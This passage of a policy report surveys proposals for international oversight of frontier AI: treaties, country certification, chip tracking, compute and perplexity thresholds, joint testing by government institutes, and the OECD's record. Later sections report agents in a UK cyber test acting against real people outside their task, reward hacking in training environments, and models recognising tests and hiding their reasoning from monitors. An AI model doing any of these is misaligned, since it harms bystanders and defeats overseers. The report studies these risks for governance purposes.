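The UN's 40-member scientific panel now does much of what the commission would have done. Ho and colleagues warned that such a commission would have little research to assess. They noted that a recent IPCC report had drawn on 14,000 papers, and that nothing comparable existed on the risks of advanced AI.

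Only the governance organization would oversee developers, and Ho and colleagues did not settle how closely. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Auditors could examine each country's regulation, as ICAO's do, or inspectors could visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They were also undecided about membership. A club of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may find it harder to recruit others later.

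To attract members, the organization could offer access to advanced models or computing power, and members could refuse AI imports from countries it had not approved. Access would appeal to most countries but would have little appeal to the United States, which already has both. Members would be responsible for enforcement, and Ho and colleagues had no separate plan in case the United States or China refused to join.

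### Certifying countries

A month later, Trager and colleagues turned the idea of import restrictions into a full scheme. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that met the international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In their example, the regulator would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Data centre operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

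National regulators would inspect developers, so that foreign officials would not see the developers' code. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but would impose any penalties itself. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid oversight by moving a project under its military.

Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, including goods whose supply chains used such AI, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In the stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. The penalties would then be automatic, so members could not leave enforcement to others, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues thought that world trade law would probably allow the restrictions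 on grounds of safety or security if no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

They also saw a risk that if a key state left the stronger version, others would follow until the scheme fell back to its weaker form or collapsed. Losing a few large markets could be enough to start this.

The comparison with aviation fails if the United States never joins, because members would then have to penalise the country whose regulator gives ICAO's audits much of their force. If applied strictly, the import rule would exclude American models and nearly all software written with their help. This would harm members immediately, while the United States might hold out for years. If China refused to join, the import rule would be hard to enforce, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models and customs officers cannot stop people from downloading them. Restrictions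 on chips would work better against China, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already had some in place in 2023.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would therefore halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. All countries could join, but the United States and China would run it.

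The main limits apply to the computation used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, training needs no permission.

The upper limit is the same figure above which Trager and colleagues would have required a licence. It is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP. Exceptions would be possible for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

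Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared facility within 120 days. A developer could still cheat with a small hidden cluster, but only very slowly, because 16 H100s at full capacity need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

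Continued AI research would make the limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. This might be feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

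An executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. The council would also approve short-notice inspections, so the draft's wording apparently lets either country block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, whose monitoring the treaty protects. Other members would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors, but would have no vote unless the council let them join it.

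Under the draft treaty, non-member countries could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft deals with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, by copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA.

All of this depends on both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. They acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They described their numbers as best guesses and said their many precedents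 were evidence that governments can agree to such rules, but not that the rules would work for AI.

### Middle powers acting without a superpower

Another proposal assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. The proposal argues that a middle power cannot win the race or make a superpower stop, so it may be tempted to ally with one and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The proposal calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and rejects it, because the ally would have no control over whether the superpower's AI was safe and could be destroyed along with everyone else.

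Forethought, a research organisation, gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become economically dominant, perhaps producing 99 per cent of world output. It therefore advises Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies with some influence over AI to help the United States, and to bargain with it while it still needs their help to beat China. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the winner could control the superintelligence it had built. If it could not, a good deal with the winner would be worthless, and even if it could, its allies would have to rely on promises that nobody could enforce once the race was over.

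Members of the proposed coalition would accept the kind of monitoring that Scher and colleagues designed. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country outside the system crossed agreed limits on dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then with broad embargoes and finally with complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the members. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, on the theory that such research amounts to an imminent armed attack.

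The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its population, so that no country would have to confront a superpower as part of a coalition too small to matter. The European Union and India together would just meet both conditions. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30 per cent of the world's output but less than 10 per cent of its population, so they would need at least one very populous partner. The export controls would depend on countries that make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them, but neither condition requires such a country to be a member.

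As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying out, and eventually each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. This answers the question that the other proposals leave open, but only if the coalition forms early. Even according to the proposal, a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept complete isolation for a chance of total victory. Economic pressure would then fail when the danger was greatest, leaving only the threat of force against a nuclear-armed state, which few governments would believe.

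### What Anthropic and OpenAI said in June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase. Anthropic warned that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems if those systems became able to build their own successors. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and expected to do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Anthropic promised research on how to do this, but proposed no international body and did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes.

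OpenAI did ask for a body four days later. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading AI efforts. They said one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. They did not say who would belong to the organization or what powers it would have. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* credited both companies with a request that only OpenAI had made.

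Altman gave more detail in July, when he proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards and assess risks. It would also give AI access to countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Ho and colleagues had suggested a similar incentive. However, China is unlikely to accept American leadership. OpenAI promised in a later policy statement to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

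Critics questioned the motives and the premise. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that OpenAI filed at about the time of its own statement. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

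According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would see its position this way, and an outside body could change that position. But until someone builds the means of verification, a company can promise to stop once every rival has verifiably stopped without having to act on the promise.

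### How far the nuclear comparison holds

OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the IAEA in 2023. The most common objection is that AI is software. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, but a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Inspectors could not recover every copy, and running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did.

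Supporters reply that states should control the chips. A chip cannot be in two places at once, frontier training needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues argued that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as further training. Controlling chips is a good answer for now, but it becomes less effective each year that developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

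AI is also mostly a civilian technology with billions of users. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and the IAEA monitors them by accounting for the fuel. But the same AI chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A compute threshold would exempt almost all users and most developers, though it would need frequent revision. Trager and colleagues saw AI's civilian character as a reason to imitate aviation oversight, since they expected military arms control to take much longer.

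Treaties can reach the private companies that build the models by binding governments, which then regulate the companies. The US Congress, for example, passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. Protecting trade secrets is harder. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about other countries' nuclear technology, and developers would fear the same from AI inspectors. If national regulators do the inspecting, as under the certification scheme, the secrets stay within the country, but a rival government then has to trust a regulator whose own country benefits from being ahead. The IAEA's rules for handling intelligence would help, although Trager and colleagues still expected leading states to withhold some information.

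A more serious difference is who gets inspected. The nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty's inspections apply to those countries. An AI regime would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, which are also the best able to refuse. The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match, because each side inspected the other. Under the START I treaty of 1991, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Anthropic cited another of these agreements, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but added that such regimes took decades to build. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

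The nuclear treaty also still limits the spread of weapons, even though four countries built them outside it. Scher and colleagues believe an AI treaty could not survive even one such failure, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. On that view, even the IAEA's stronger inspections would be too weak a model. If the Internet Governance Project is right that no all-powerful AI is coming, a regime that misses some violations could still do a lot of good, and ICAO's audits would be the better guide.

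## Whether outsiders can check what a developer is doing

Any limit on frontier development needs someone outside the company who can tell whether the company is keeping to it. How much an outsider can see depends first on the size of a training run. The number of operations in a run can be estimated as six times the number of the model's active parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. A token is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for any one token, which in many large models is only some of them. The six is the number of operations per active parameter per token, with about two to predict the next token and four to work out how to correct the weights.

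Training a model with 10¹² active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, some 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. To finish training in that time, the developer needs roughly 39,000 chips, which would cost about $1.2 billion at the H100 price that Scher and colleagues gave with their draft treaty.

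### What a training site reveals

An order of that size leaves records with the chip maker, the server builder and the bank. The chips alone draw about 27 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling could raise the total to around 50 megawatts, roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes. A power company has to agree to supply that much, and infrared satellites can detect the heat from the cooling equipment.

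A developer's electricity use doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's internal figures. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The chips that would have done this work can run experiments or reinforcement learning instead, so Anthropic's electricity use would look much the same whether or not it kept its word.

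A developer willing to wait longer can also use a smaller site. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes just under a year and needs about 13 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary commercial data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes rogue data centres as difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead.

### Five means of verification

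A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. It needs no new technology, and because so few companies make these chips, governments could quickly start collecting data on new sales. Chips already in use are harder to register because owners have resold, moved or smuggled some of them, so the registry would begin with gaps of unknown size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a deadline for declaring existing chips, but a deadline would work only for owners who complied.

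Inspectors in a data centre could check the chips against the registry. They could also look at how the chips are cabled together, because training a large model needs faster links between chips than most other work does. They could do both now if a government let them in. Finding out what the chips are computing, without seeing the developer's code, is still a research problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* discusses whether different kinds of work produce recognisable patterns in high-level measurements of a chip's activity. If they do, an inspector might be able to tell whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

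Cloud companies could report customers who rent enough computing power for frontier training. A provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how long, but usually not what the customer built. Reporting could start as soon as governments agreed on what it should cover. But a customer could split the work between providers in several countries, so somebody would have to combine their reports. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, belong to companies that run their own clouds, and those companies would be reporting on themselves.

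Manufacturers could build checks into the chips themselves. A chip might keep a tamper-proof log, confirm its location, or limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips so that its owner can't combine thousands of them in one training run. These mechanisms would intrude least on a developer's secrets, but they are the least ready. Someone has to design them, test them against attack and build them into new chips, and older chips will keep working without them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* lists methods that states can use later only if research on them begins early. It also warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands a cheater aided by highly capable AI.

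Employees know what a developer's chips are used for, and a government can protect whistleblowers without any new technology. Mills's account of the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, the best public one, came from insiders. But a scheme that relies on whistleblowers cannot guarantee that anyone will speak up. In a secret military project, an employee who talked to foreign inspectors would risk prison.

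Evading all five checks at once would be much harder than evading any one of them, because a state would have to keep its chips off the registry, find a power supply that wouldn't attract attention, and trust everyone who worked on the project to keep it secret. For the next few years, though, verification would depend mostly on records, visits and people, all of which require the host government's cooperation.

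### How compute thresholds become outdated

A compute threshold is useful to inspectors because they can estimate from the chips and the running time whether a developer could have crossed it. The developer also knows before starting a run whether the rule will apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, just below the run in the example.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many far less. 机器之心 reported that the models below that level included some that advanced the frontier. A rule that relied on this compute threshold alone would miss some of the most capable models.

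Better methods are the main reason. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that is right, a developer could match the model in the example with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, which about 4,300 chips can do in 90 days. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which the European Union already uses. In the example, that would gain regulators a little over two years. Each reduction also brings in more models that have fallen far behind the frontier, and regulators then have to decide which of them to ignore.

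Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. He also wrote that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. An inspector would therefore learn more from a company's total computing power, and how the company divides it, than from the size of one run. The allocation of compute is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well staff oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

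Reinforcement learning weakens compute thresholds in another way. While a model attempts its practice tasks, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers customers, and the developer can spread that work over several sites. A law can count this computation towards the threshold, but inspectors would have trouble measuring it.

Open-weight models avoid the threshold for a different reason. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, without a run large enough to attract attention. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested such models on cyber tasks. Two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this narrow, a coalition that restricts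 a dangerous hacking ability in closed models has about half a year before people can download a model with a similar ability.

### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A rule can instead apply to what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network without help. Efficiency gains do not weaken a capability threshold, because it does not depend on how the developer built the model. But testers usually find out that a model is dangerous only after it exists. A low score may also mean that they failed to draw out an ability the model has. And a test stops being useful once every new model passes it.

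On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing models by perplexity, which developers can measure earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

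Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI followed on 30 November with a broader call for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up. Perplexity suits such limits because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, it does not reach a maximum as ordinary test scores do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

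OpenAI also published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model. At the new rate, they would take about four months, which is less time than most governments need to reach an agreement. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the small sample. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes the sample's size but doubts that it explains the curve.

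Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as four OpenAI models illustrate. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

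| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also pointed to the gain from GPT-4o to o3 and attributed much of it to reinforcement learning.

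Kaplan's next objection was that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how training ends, or train the model for something other than predicting the next token, and still get a good product after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, whereas a company that wanted a worse capability score would have to make its product worse or lie about it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. They thought auditors would catch anything so crude, but would have to read the training code and data to find subtler tricks, and even then it might be unclear what counted as cheating.

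The most important safety objection to a cap on pretraining is that it could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach the model to seek a high score by bad means. Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is thin evidence, because there were only four models and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour, as Kaplan acknowledged.

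Larsen and colleagues still favoured a perplexity limit. They thought the gains from reinforcement learning showed that the limit was incomplete, and that other limits could be added later. They worried more about "overhang", the unused discoveries that pile up if companies stop training stronger models but keep finding better methods. Another developer could steal these discoveries, or a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up with the old trend very quickly. Gan found the same problem with chips that accumulate during a pause. To keep discoveries from piling up, Larsen and colleagues also wanted to restrict research on pretraining methods, a restriction that would be much harder for an outsider to check.

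Nobody has yet said who would do the measuring. Loss figures from different companies are not comparable when they are measured on different material, as they were in November, when OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.732 and Anthropic's 0.225. Larsen and colleagues noted that Pachocki had named no adjudicator, and thought a third party could easily prepare a shared test set. A trusted institute in a small country could keep the test set secret and run the test if developers gave it access to their models before reinforcement learning. Publishing the results might do harm, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues this kind of information makes a race more dangerous. Pachocki conceded that competitors could see more clearly from his figures where OpenAI stood. The institute could avoid this problem by reporting only whether each company was within the limit.

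Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supported a waiting period before a company uses a new internal model for that research. Outsiders could verify the waiting period only from records of what the company's staff and AI agents had been doing.

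### The institutes' joint tests

The international network of government testing institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network adopted the new name along with a new focus on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

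In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, on whether it invented facts when summarising a text, and on its performance in several languages. Members documented their methods so that they could see how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The network's report focused on lessons for future joint tests more than on the model's scores.

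The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safety across languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models prompts translated into ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) also tested how well an AI system could grade the answers in place of a person. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI graders did not always agree with the human ones. A government that relied on English tests graded by an AI could therefore misjudge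 how a model behaves towards its own citizens.

The same nine members carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, which was published in July 2025. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the risks as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because each attempt involves a long series of actions, and small differences in the tools or the time allowed can change the outcome. UK AISI described the goal as building common practices for testing agents, so this exercise too was mainly about method.

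The three exercises were meant to find out why results differ, so they give little idea of how far two institutes would disagree about the danger of a new frontier model. Enforcing a capability threshold would require knowing this. If one institute's test puts a model just above the limit and another's puts it just below, the developer will cite the lower result.

The network (NAAIMES) published its first guidance document in 2026 to reduce such disagreements. It covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, record the results and find errors in the test itself. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explained that for results to be comparable, evaluators need to agree on the settings under which the model produces its answers and on how to score them. Three members also published their own advice around the network's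 2026 meeting in Seoul. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI product as well as the model inside it, as part of its wider work on standards. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except details that would help someone misuse a model or prepare it for the test. France's institute advised evaluators with limited budgets to first identify the decision the test is supposed to inform, and to start with a quick check that shows whether a longer one is worthwhile.

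Small institutes can do much of this work. Kenya and Singapore took part in tests alongside much larger countries, and knowledge of a language such as Kiswahili was useful. They also did not need a developer's permission to download an open-weight model. But the network cannot require anyone to provide a model, and the United States, home to most frontier developers, is the only member missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

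### Who gets access to unreleased models

The UK government says that its institute tests leading systems before and after deployment. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and developers have used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. But access before release depends on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. By December the institute was publishing results from pre-deployment tests, so it still had some access. But because developers can refuse, the UK cannot promise other countries that it will have tested the next model.

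The American institute also works by agreement with the developers, although the US government can put pressure on them that the British government cannot. No institute in a small country has comparable access on its own.

Longer access to a company comes with other conditions. METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent part of October 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which findings depended on the missing material. METR also noted that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.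 A foreign government reading the report therefore has to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that other experts might read differently.

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as compute use. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. These evaluators would be the closest thing yet to resident inspectors. Their independence will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can report a problem when the company objects. Governments could ask for more information than the public gets, under confidentiality rules like the IAEA's. A coalition could nominate evaluators from countries with no frontier developer, who would have less reason to pass on what they learned.

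Evaluators also need a secure place to run tests. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside the task they had been given. Staff had allowed the agents to use the internet, as a real attacker would. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new institute with a dozen staff would struggle to provide the same protection, so small countries have a reason to share a testing site or specialise in less hazardous tests.

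### Warnings from the UK institute

Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, so they use monitors to stop an agent before it does harm. The monitor is often another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) uses 25 expert interviews to assess whether people will still be able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It predicts that all three will become harder unless someone intervenes.

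By December the institute had evidence from its own tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described this as a growing problem for oversight because incidents had already shown that agents sometimes misbehave.

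The companies have seen some of the same changes. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text when told to. These findings count against Kaplan's case for leaving pretraining uncapped, because stronger pretraining may produce models that show less of their reasoning. Kaplan accepted the risk but replied that monitors will improve along with the models, though UK AISI's results suggest that developers should not rely on this improvement.

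The institute also found that frontier models often recognise that they may be in a test. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in actual use, and a more realistic test solves the problem only until the next model recognises that test too. Records of what a model has done inside the company are better evidence, but for now the company decides which outsiders can read them.

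## The record of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD runs the only international scheme in which frontier developers publicly report how they manage risk. In 2019 it produced the first intergovernmental AI principles, and since 2024 it has housed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States belongs to both organisations and China to neither. All of this work is soft law, so its seven-year record gives some idea of what oversight can achieve without penalties.

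### How the OECD makes a recommendation

The OECD's council, on which every member government sits, can adopt a Decision, which binds all members except those that abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. It chose a Recommendation for AI. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that such a text is a political commitment, which adhering governments are expected to do their best to implement. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere.

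In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form a group of experts to help draft principles for AI. More than 50 people joined from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met four times, the committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. The text has five principles for everyone involved in AI, which cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. It also has five recommendations for governments, on research, access to data and computing, policy, skills and international cooperation. None of these sets a limit precise enough to establish whether a developer has broken it. For example, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the text does not define "unreasonable" or name anyone to decide which risks qualify.

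Soft law such as the OECD AI Principles is easy to update. An OECD committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. A wider revision followed in May 2024, after generative AI had spread. It added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it dealt with misuse and disinformation. The next full review is not due until 2029.

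### How peer pressure is meant to work

Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) points out that OECD instruments carry no sanctions and rely only on the peer pressure created by publishing information and comparing governments' performance. For AI, the OECD invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report their new policies twice a year. It puts these in a public database so that other governments can compare them, and it now publishes an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation.

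In a five-year review of the principles, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 AI policies in the database. Of the 46 countries that had adhered to them, 41 had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017. The strategies had a lot in common with the principles, but governments had many other reasons to take up AI in those years, and most would have wanted to fund research and train workers without the OECD's advice. The governments also reported on their own policies, and the OECD was reviewing its own work.

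Some adhering governments told the OECD that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures, and several said that regulation was also needed. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier systems. The review's chart of the main risks from advanced AI is based on only seven replies.

Peer pressure on AI is also weaker than in finance, where being on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list makes business more expensive for a country. Countries face no similar financial penalty when their AI policies compare badly with their neighbours'. Most of the governments under pressure also have no frontier developer to regulate.

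### From principles to law

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its principles, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from them. China has endorsed some of the OECD's wording, but only as a member of the G20.

Of the OECD's work on AI, its definition of an AI system has had the most influence on law. The 2023 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. According to the OECD's review, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted this definition. The American standards institute NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its risk management guidance. Britain and Israel wrote national principles that reflect the OECD's principles, which South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye also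 drew on for their strategies or governance frameworks.

A shared definition of AI helps companies that sell in several markets, since they do not have to check in each one whether their product counts as AI. It helps little in overseeing frontier development, because it covers spam filters as well as the most capable models. A rule for frontier models needs a further criterion, such as a compute or capability threshold, and the Recommendation has neither.

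### GPAI before the merger

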